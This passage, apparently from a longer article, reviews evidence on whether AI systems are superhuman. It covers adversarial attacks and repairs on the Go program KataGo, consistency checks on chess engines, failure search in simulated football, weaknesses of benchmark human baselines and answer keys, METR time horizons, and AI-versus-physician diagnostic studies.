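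A program can do well by one definition of "superhuman" and badly by another. For example, deeper search may remove a mistake that no human would have made.

### Training on hand-made positions

To repair the weakness, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions based on the adversary's strategy. That share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more examples. By May 2023, Wang and colleagues had trained their adversary further against the repaired network and could still win 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits per move.

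Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's December 2023 network, which had received a full year of the extra training. Their fine-tuned adversary won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536. They estimate that this network plays above human level with only 64 visits. The paper's introduction reports that the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing used for the defence, but doesn't give KataGo's visit count.

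The new adversary still won by capturing a ring, but it built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. The extra training may have blocked most versions of the attack and left only a narrow one.

Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which makes larger rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 1,024. Including training inherited from earlier adversaries, it took 3,671 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 graphics processor), about 9% of the compute used to train the network. The final round of fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the network's training compute.

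A person can still copy these attacks, but it is harder than before. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes Pelrine's attempts against the December 2023 network. With the first attack, he failed more than 20 times before winning at 512 visits. In that game, he prepared the capture with a move that also threatened to cut off part of the ring, so the move would have been natural even for someone not planning to capture the rest. The attack using the larger ring was easier, and he won with it at 4,096 visits after two failed attempts.

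Tseng and colleagues also wanted to know whether KataGo had weaknesses unrelated to rings. They went back to an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to capture rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It found what they call the gift attack:

1. The adversary sets up a group that KataGo should be able to capture.
2. KataGo places a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones for nothing.
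3. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but a rule called superko forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position.
4. The adversary uses the delay to make its group safe, which can swing the game.

This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits and required about 6% as much computing as the network. KataGo's mistake is strange because it was trained with the superko rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. Giving away the stones would have gained nothing even without the rule.

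The gift attack is much weaker when KataGo searches more deeply. Pelrine won with it when KataGo used no search, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo didn't offer the stones. After Wu added examples to the training, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. That result is consistent with this adversary still winning up to 1.5% of games, but it is little evidence of how a new adversary would do.

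### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's training included only a few examples of each attack, and new adversaries appeared months apart. For their second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and its original adversary. In each round, they trained the network on 82% self-play games and 18% games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved network. They repeated this nine times.

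The defender quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games with 256 visits. It could usually still defend against earlier adversaries. It lost some strength in ordinary play during the training, and the 2022 network beat the final defender in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. The final defender's estimated Elo rating was still about 5,000, more than 1,000 points above any human's.

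The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The adversary had used 26% as much computing as the defender, including all the earlier rounds.

A real attacker would probably not have access to the defender's earlier versions. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries directly against the final defender. The first used 5% as much computing as the defender and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The second used 9% as much and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

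Both adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than the defender in the 512-visit games, but deeper search doesn't explain their success. With only 64 visits, they and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of games against opponents using 512. The two 600-visit adversaries' poor results against 4,096 visits are weaker evidence of a successful defence than they seem, because although both had stopped improving in training, the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

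The attacks still had a lot in common. The adversaries from all nine rounds and the two new ones captured rings, although the ring's position and the shape inside it varied. A person who had learned to defend against one version could almost certainly defend against the others, but the AI defender had to learn each version separately. In one typical loss, it had one last chance to save its ring and could have done so by capturing one of several exposed stones. Instead it protected a connection between two parts of the ring, and the adversary captured the whole ring on the next move.

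### Changing the network

Wu had partly blamed the mistake on KataGo's convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. Like KataGo, the program learned by self-play, and its training took 563 GPU-days.

With 65,536 visits, the transformer's estimated rating was 3,974, slightly above the highest any human had reached. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, reports that the program beat one professional, Yilun Yang, and split two games with another, Ryan Li. Li won the first after a complicated opening pattern that has troubled other programs, and agreed to avoid it in the second. These three games show that the program could compete with professionals, but they can't confirm that it was superhuman.

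The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, although it had trained only against a convolutional network. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting by capturing a ring.

These results are strong evidence that the mistake doesn't require a convolutional network, but they aren't evidence that beating the transformer takes little computing. Including the training it inherited, the adversary had used more than four times as much computing as the transformer. The fine-tuning alone took 409 GPU-days, 73% as much as the transformer used.

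The transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where the distances are much shorter, which weakens the objection that its 16 layers may have been too few to judge a large ring. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with similar settings. Both programs became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger at ordinary Go, but the convolutional one became vulnerable at a lower level of strength, so the transformer may have been slightly more robust.

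Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play, which both programs used, causes the weakness. They recommend trying methods that train against a varied population of opponents, but haven't tested whether this would remove it.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had more success with ResTNet, a network that places transformer layers between convolutional ones (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*). They trained a ResTNet and an ordinary convolutional network of the same depth on a million games by strong human players. Each then faced the original adversary 720 times, 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary's success rate was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet.

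The comparison is well controlled because both networks learned from the same games for the same number of steps. ResTNet was also better at judging who would own the stones in the ring, and at predicting whether a group could escape from a ladder, another pattern that can stretch across the whole board. The convolutional network had learned from human games and still lost 70% of the time, so self-play can't be the only cause of the weakness. Large rings are rare in human games too, which suggests that a lack of examples matters wherever the games come from.

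Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against ResTNet. Wu's hand-made positions had reduced the original adversary's win rate to zero, but fine-tuned adversaries then won most of their games. ResTNet's 23.91% therefore measures only its resistance to one old attack, and a new adversary might do much better.

### How much the repairs helped

Tseng and colleagues report these results for the main attacks. The last column includes the training each adversary inherited from earlier ones.

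| Program attacked | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's computing as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
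| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Defender after nine rounds | New adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 10% in the first row is a newer estimate than Wang and colleagues' own figure of about 14%.

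None of the repaired programs is human-robust, since an amateur could almost always avoid the mistakes that lose them games. But the repairs made KataGo harder to beat when it searches deeply. The original adversary won 72% of games against the 2022 network even at ten million visits. Against the repaired KataGo networks, the highest win rate for an adversary at 65,536 visits was 56%.

*Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the research, concludes that new attacks took more computing to find than the original one. This is true of the attacks that work against deep search. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, the one with larger rings 3,671, and the ninth adversary 7,337. At shallow search, however, the repaired program could be easier to attack. After 500 GPU-days, one new adversary was winning more than 60% of games against the nine-round defender at 256 visits. The original adversary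 had taken longer to learn to beat the unrepaired network.

Defending against a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a Go program might become fully robust if it could train against enough different attacks. Finding enough of them is difficult because an attacker needs only one important variation that the defender's training missed.

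The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing a larger and stronger type of network that month, but the team did not test it because they would have had to adapt their software. Nobody appears to have published a newly trained attack on those larger networks, including the versions from 2025 and 2026. New adversaries won many games against all three of the repaired KataGo networks they were trained against, so the current networks probably have exploitable weaknesses too. How often an attack would succeed, and how much computation it would take, are unknown.

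### Contradictions and blind spots in chess engines

Chess engines also make mistakes that a person can recognise. People can rarely judge an engine's evaluation of a difficult position directly, so Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board changes nothing about the game. An engine that gives the two versions different evaluations must be wrong about at least one of them.

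Researchers generated 200,000 chess positions without pawns and compared Leela Chess Zero's evaluation of each one with its evaluations of the rotated and mirrored versions, which should be the same. The engine used 400 search steps per position. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of expected score. The evaluations differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions.

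Leela was more consistent on ordinary positions. When Fluri and colleagues swapped the two players' pieces in 400,000 positions from a database of real games, only 0.07% of the evaluations changed by more than 0.1. They also played Leela's recommended move and checked whether its evaluation stayed about the same. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move that let the opponent force checkmate. Its estimated chance of winning was 68% before the move and 0% afterwards.

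Using eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A deliberate search for failures, which repeatedly altered positions and kept the changes that made Leela's evaluations disagree more, found more of the largest contradictions than random testing did, but fewer small ones. When Leela used 1,600 search steps, random testing found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, while three runs of the deliberate search found them in 0.2% to 0.5%. Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions in Stockfish, but the two engines express their evaluations differently, so the results can't be compared directly.

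These failures are evidence that the engines misjudge some positions, but not of a way to beat either engine. An attacker would have to steer a game into a position the engine misjudges, then play well enough to win from there. The largest set of failures comes from artificial positions that rarely occur in high-level games.

Fortresses are a better-known blind spot. In a fortress, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the stronger side can't break through, however much material it has. An engine that gives too much weight to extra pieces may evaluate a position as winning when any experienced player would recognise it as a draw. The Penrose Institute published an extreme example in 2017. White has only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and several pawns. But Black's queen and rooks are trapped behind pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so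 White can draw by keeping the king on light ones. Engines of the time usually evaluated the position as an easy win for Black.

Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied such positions in *Diversifying AI* (2023). They trained a group of AlphaZero players to use different styles. Together, the players solved twice as many difficult puzzles, including Penrose positions, as ordinary AlphaZero, and the group gained about 50 Elo points when the researchers chose a suitable player for each opening. This suggests that training for variety can uncover moves that ordinary self-play misses, but the group's opponents weren't trying to exploit it.

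Human players once used similar blind spots to win games. In 2008, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then a leading chess engine, in an online blitz game by blocking the board with pawns. Rybka evaluated its position as better, so it kept avoiding a draw by the fifty-move rule, which applies after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The moves it made to avoid the draw weakened its position, and it lost. Engines have since become much stronger, and the game shows only that this kind of anti-computer play worked against an older engine at a fast pace.

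A different kind of chess program, which learns the rules from example games, has much more obvious weaknesses. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained small language models on records of chess games and tried to make them play illegal moves. One model, trained on 10 million games of random legal moves, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves the model rated most likely, and in 67% when the opponent played at random. This rose to 97% when the opponent chose moves that made an illegal reply as likely as possible. These models weren't strong players, and the attack wouldn't work on Stockfish or Leela, which choose only from legal moves.

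### Why chess has no known equivalent of the ring attack

Nobody appears to have trained an opponent that reliably beats a current top chess engine while remaining weak at ordinary chess. When Fluri and colleagues reviewed earlier attacks on superhuman game programs, they listed several for Go and none for chess. Chess engines may be harder to exploit, or perhaps nobody has searched hard enough.

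The Go attack took more than 2,000 GPU-days and a specially designed training method. A smaller attempt in chess might have failed without anyone publishing the result. Hobbyists have spent decades trying to beat chess engines, which makes a simple trick unlikely. But many people had also practised against KataGo before a trained adversary found the ring attack.

There are also reasons to expect chess engines to be harder to attack. In Go, the adversary can play badly for most of the game and recover everything by capturing one large group. A chess player who falls that far behind is likely to be checkmated before any trick can work. Draws are another obstacle, because a chess engine's mistake may turn a winning position into a draw without giving the opponent any chance to win.

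Chess engines may also benefit from their game's smaller board. When Tseng and colleagues tried their attacks on smaller Go boards, neither the ring attack nor the gift attack won games on boards below 11 by 11. A chess board is 8 by 8, so there may be less room for a danger that develops too slowly for the engine's search to detect. This is only suggestive, because the adversaries had trained mainly on full-sized boards and Go and chess are different games.

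Stockfish also examines far more positions per second than KataGo, so its search has more chances to correct an error in its evaluation. Leela would be a more natural first target because it combines a large neural network with tree search, much as KataGo does. A convincing test would train an adversary against a fixed copy of Leela, then try the resulting strategy against Leela with increasing amounts of search. Until someone runs a test on that scale, the lack of a known exploit is only weak evidence about a top chess engine's worst-case performance.

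### Finding bad positions in simulated football

The weakness of programs trained by self-play also appears outside board games. TiZero plays Google Research Football, a simulation of 11-a-side football, and it beat earlier learned programs by a wide margin after 45 days of training. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used a method called MADRID to search for starting positions in which weaker programs did better than TiZero, instead of training a new opponent.

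They compared TiZero with 51 other programs: 48 earlier versions of itself and three built-in programs of different difficulty. For each starting position, they let one of these programs play against TiZero, then let TiZero play against itself. A team scored 1 if it got the first goal, −1 if it conceded it and 0 if nobody scored in the short test period. The measure of TiZero's weakness was

regret = (other program's score against TiZero) − (TiZero's score against itself)

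For example, if the other program scores a goal from a position where TiZero scores none when playing itself, the regret is 1. MADRID divided the pitch into 160 areas and looked for a high-regret position with the ball in each area. It repeatedly made small random changes to the positions of the players and the ball, and kept the changes that increased the regret.

On random positions, TiZero was slightly better than the other programs on average. On the positions MADRID selected, a nominally weaker program did better about 90% of the time, and it scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. Some positions may look worse for TiZero than they are, because Samvelyan and colleagues averaged only four attempts for each and kept the highest results. They also placed the players directly, so the results don't show whether an opponent could force these positions in a normal match. They compared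 TiZero only with other programs, and the results don't establish that it was superhuman to begin with.

The recordings show mistakes that a human player would recognise. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted, and three defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball. Near the opposing goal, TiZero often shot from a narrow angle or kept the ball when a teammate had a better chance, whereas even the easiest built-in program usually passed.

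## Benchmark scores set against human scores

KataGo and TiZero play against opponents, so a tester who suspects a weakness can bring in a different opponent. A language model taking a benchmark answers a fixed list of questions, so the claim that it is superhuman rests on comparing its score with a human score. If people get 89% on a reading benchmark and the model gets 92%, its developer may announce that it reads better than humans, even though the people may have had little reason to try hard and the answer key may contain mistakes. The model might also fail the same questions if they were slightly reworded.

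### Who the humans were

Much of the early evidence for superhuman language understanding came from SuperGLUE, a set of ten English tests with a human score for each. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores came from. By then, the best systems beat people on six of the ten tests, and the human baseline had fallen to eighth on the leaderboard.

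People usually answered far fewer questions than the systems did. In BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the human score came from 100 questions, about 3% of the test. People got 89.0% and the best of the five leading systems got 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the 3.4-point gap could easily be luck.

Pay also varied widely. Workers on one reading test, ReCoRD, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which gave them little reason to reread a difficult passage, while SuperGLUE paid $23.75 an hour for the tests it ran itself. On most of the tests, however, the human side looked stronger because the "human" answer was a majority vote of several workers, which is usually more accurate than one person's.

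Some systems also scored well without the ability the test was meant to measure. In one kind of test, the reader decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. Some systems did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because workers asked to write a contradiction often added a word such as "not". When researchers wrote examples where such clues pointed to the wrong answer, the accuracy of BERT, a leading model at the time, fell to chance or below.

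Declerck and colleagues concluded that these scores did not show whether models or people were better at understanding language. Today's models are far stronger, but the methods for comparing them with people have improved less. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of newer models and found that their design and documentation were still too weak to support firm comparisons.

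The choice of humans can matter even more than their pay. Researchers have long tested learning programs on about 60 old Atari video games, using the scale

normalised score = 100% × (program − random player) / (human − random player)

A program that matches the human baseline scores 100%. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) converted the human world records for 58 Atari games to this scale and found a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, then a leading program, had a median of about 200%.

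Suppose that in one game a random player scores 100 points, the baseline human 1,100 and the record holder 44,100. Measured by improvement over random play, a program that scores 2,100 gets 200% against the baseline but about 4.5% (2,000 / 44,000) against the record. Rainbow's actual median against the records was 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games.

Time limits distorted the comparison further. Testers usually stopped the AI's games after 30 minutes, but people had set the records over several hours. Under stricter test rules, Rainbow beat one human record with the 30-minute limit and three without it.

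Comparing a program's average score with a world record is biased against the program. A record is somebody's best result from an unknown number of attempts, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues averaged the program's score over 100 games. A program whose average beats the record is clearly better than any known human at that game, but one whose average falls short might still outscore the record holder in a typical game.

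### When people write the answer key

People write the answer keys for most language tests, whereas an Atari game counts the points itself. Declerck and colleagues found mistakes in several of SuperGLUE's answer keys. According to one passage, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. Another key marks "mass of the object" as a correct answer for a cause of changes in motion but marks "the object's mass" as incorrect.

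If a benchmark's answer key is right 95% of the time, a reader who never makes a mistake scores 95%, because the key marks their correct answers to the remaining questions as wrong. A system that has learned the key-writers' habits from thousands of similar examples could score higher by repeating their errors, so a higher score near the top of the scale may reflect less accurate reading.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposed a way to compare the accuracy of people and a model when the true answers are unknown. Several people label the same items independently. Their agreement with each other gives an upper bound on their average accuracy, and the model's agreement with their pooled answer gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

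The ceiling works because people who are usually right must usually agree. Suppose two annotators, the people who label the items, are right with probabilities *a* and *b*, and each is at least as likely to be right when the other is. Both are then right at least *a* × *b* of the time, and whenever both are right they agree. Averaging over all pairs gives

average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

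where the average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. If the average agreement is 81%, the annotators are right at most 90% of the time on average.

For the floor, compare the model with the annotators' majority answer:

agreement = P(majority right, model right) + P(majority wrong, model makes the same mistake)

accuracy = P(majority right, model right) + P(majority wrong, model right)

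When the majority of annotators is right, the model is right exactly when it agrees with them. The model's accuracy is therefore at least as high as its rate of agreement with the majority, provided that when the majority is wrong, the model gives the true answer at least as often as it repeats the majority's mistake. If this lower bound on the model's accuracy is above the upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

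Xu and colleagues applied this method to a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 10,000 sentence pairs and five annotators per pair. The best model's floor was 91.9%, above the annotators' ceiling of 90.4%. On a test that grades the sentiment of a text on five levels, the best model's floor was 59.1%, well below the human ceiling, so the method could not show that the model was better than people.

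They report 99.99% confidence in the sentence-pair result, but they calculated it using a ceiling of 87.9%, which leaves out the annotators' agreement with themselves. That ceiling is an approximation and can fall below the true average when annotators differ in skill. With the guaranteed ceiling of 90.4%, the same formula gives only about 70% confidence.

The assumption about shared mistakes is also hard to check. A model trained on similar workers' labels may have picked up their errors, in which case its agreement with the annotators would overstate its accuracy. Xu and colleagues could confirm the assumption only on pictures of coloured shapes, where they knew the right answers. Even if the assumption holds, the method shows only that a model beats the average annotator, who may be much less accurate than an expert.

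### Right once and right every time

If a model answered 98% of questions correctly and its errors were independent, it would have about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of getting ten questions in a row right, and about a 13% chance of getting 100 in a row right. Someone who uses a model for a long chain of steps that must all be right therefore needs to know more than its average accuracy.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 136 families of four questions. The questions in a family test the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered all 544 questions six times, without tools.

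From these six tries, they estimated how often a model would be right on four tries at every question in a family, or 16 correct answers in all. If a model gets a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. With five correct tries, this is 5/15, or one third. The result for a family is the product over its four questions, so one slip in 24 tries cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%.

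| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family | All 16 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |

The five best models averaged 97% on single tries and 86% when they had to succeed on all 16 tries. Small gaps between models on single tries can become large when all 16 must succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

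The last column applies the die-rolling formula to each model's single-try score. These estimates are much too pessimistic because real errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got nearly every question either always right or always wrong, so it scored almost the same on four tries as on one.

Rewording the question reveals more, because failing one version only weakly predicted that a model would fail the other three, so these errors were closer to independent. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failure had failures on only one version, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries.

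Different models also tend to fail on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Models answered that version wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but gave only 11 wrong answers on the other three versions combined. A second model asked to check the first is therefore less likely to catch its mistakes than their separate error rates suggest.

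These results don't show that people are more reliable, because nobody asked the same person all four versions of a question four times each. There is therefore no human figure comparable to the models' 86%. Four people answered the first question in each family once, without a calculator, and were right 90.8% of the time. The best models beat that on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three of the four people solved. If human errors were independent, people would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time, but human errors probably cluster too.

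The comparison also depends on the mix of questions. On the full set of candidate questions, people did best on pictures and worst on mathematics and rule-following. The models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures, and 73% of their wrong answers came from visual mistakes. A test with more picture questions would narrow or reverse the models' lead.

### The same model with different software

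A model's benchmark score depends on its settings, just as KataGo's strength depends on its number of visits. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 tries right in 35% of families at a low reasoning setting and in 68% at the highest.

The rules and software of the test can matter as much. Under the stricter rules that Toromanoff and colleagues used, Rainbow's median score against the Atari records fell from 4.2% to 2.6% with the same 30-minute limit. One of those rules made the game repeat some of the program's actions at random, so the program couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

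Suppose one language model solves 95% of a set of puzzles with software adapted to it and 70% with the standard software, while a second model solves 80% with the standard software. The 95% is good evidence of what the first model can do with suitable software, but the standard scores are fairer for ranking the two, and the second model's is higher. If people can solve every puzzle, even a score of 100% would show only that a model matches them.

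### How time horizons shrink

Another way to compare models with people is to measure how long people take to do the tasks that models attempt. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, which evaluates AI models, publishes the results. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, mostly in software, and times their successful attempts.

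METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon comes from a curve fitted to each model's results. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two numbers imply a *k* of about 0.81. The same curve gives a horizon of about 9 minutes at 90% success and about 30 seconds at 99%.

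The 99% figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. The curve may also be wrong in places. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. In that range, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot, so GPT-5's 25-minute horizon is probably less certain than its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

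A model's success rate can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR runs each model six times on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance of success on every run, it would be expected to succeed all six times on only one task in 64. Somebody who knows which tasks the model can do may therefore rely on it for those, although its average is only 50%.

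Time horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5 and become harder to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' skills in AI research are still improving fast and getting harder to measure.

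The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only successful human attempts, which makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are and the models look weaker. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR's tasks also differ from most jobs in having clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The people who attempt them know as little about the project as a new contractor would. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that a model is skilled at self-contained software tasks, but much weaker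 evidence that it can replace an experienced employee.

### Repeating questions and searching for failures

Running a test repeatedly shows how consistently a model answers its questions, but it can't reveal a weakness that none of those questions test. For example, a Go program could beat the same ordinary players a million times without any of them building the ring of stones that would expose its weakness.

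Humanity's First Exam did involve some deliberate searching, since Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel failed it. But they finished writing the exam in July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models they tested came out afterwards. Testing those newer models is therefore like playing KataGo's original adversary against a repaired network. Success shows that a new model has overcome many of the older models' weaknesses, but a search aimed at the new model might find others.

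Dynabench, a testing platform that Declerck and colleagues describe, comes closer to adversarial search. People look at a model's answers and write new questions to make that model fail. On one Dynabench test about pictures, other people then answered the questions to confirm that humans could answer them. The models scored far below these people.

A model's score on questions written to expose its weaknesses shouldn't replace its average score on ordinary questions. Writers who have found one weakness may keep targeting it, and the questions they produce may be rare in normal use. A model could fail most of them and still answer ordinary questions more accurately than people do.

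## AI and physicians on the same cases

Medical researchers often give an AI system and a group of physicians the same cases and compare their accuracy. The correct diagnosis usually comes from later evidence such as a biopsy, so the answer key is often more reliable than one written by crowd workers. But the result depends on which physicians take part, what help they have and how the researchers choose the cases.

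Much of the early work used medical images. McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google program on old mammograms from 25,856 British and 3,097 American women whose later records showed who had cancer. The program's false alarm rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than that of the original American readings, and its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 points lower. Compared with the first radiologist to read each British scan, the differences were 1.2 and 2.7 points. British screening uses two radiologists, however, and the program was only about as accurate as their joint decision.

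Two reviews found that few studies could support strong claims. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) found 82 studies of disease detection from images, but only 14 tested programs and professionals on the same images from outside the program's training data. In those 14, the programs detected 87.0% of disease and the professionals 86.4%. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined 81 non-randomised studies. Nine were prospective, meaning they collected new patients' data as the study went on, and six took place in a real clinic. The median study compared its program with four experts. Yet 61 of the 81 abstracts described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians, and only 31 said that further prospective studies were needed.

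### A patient who answers only when asked

A radiologist starts with a finished image, but a physician with a new patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Nori, Daswani and colleagues, in *SDBench*, describe a Microsoft benchmark that includes these decisions. Its hardest cases are 304 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which publishes detailed accounts of difficult patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Each case runs as follows:

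1. The AI system or physician reads a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis.
2. They ask questions or order tests, in as many rounds as they like.
3. A language model called the gatekeeper, which has the full case, releases only what they ask for.
4. They commit to a diagnosis, and a second language model grades it from 1 to 5 against the published one. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, so a diagnosis can be slightly incomplete and still pass.

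If somebody orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result, because replying "not available" would reveal which tests those doctors had thought worthwhile. However, the invented results come from a model with access to the answer, so they may mislead less often than real ones do. The physicians used the same gatekeeper, but typing questions to a computer differs more from their normal work than from a language model's.

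Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play five doctors. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes their roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second chooses up to three tests per round. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work.

In one case, a patient had months of falls, weak legs and easy bruising, along with bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO identified scurvy as a possibility from the patient's gastric bypass and low fruit intake, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

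Nori and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2026 that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the NEJM cases correctly. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of cases, from more typical emergency patients, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Even with 50 cases on each side, the difference between 83% and 36% would have a margin of error of about 17 points.

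### What the physicians could look up

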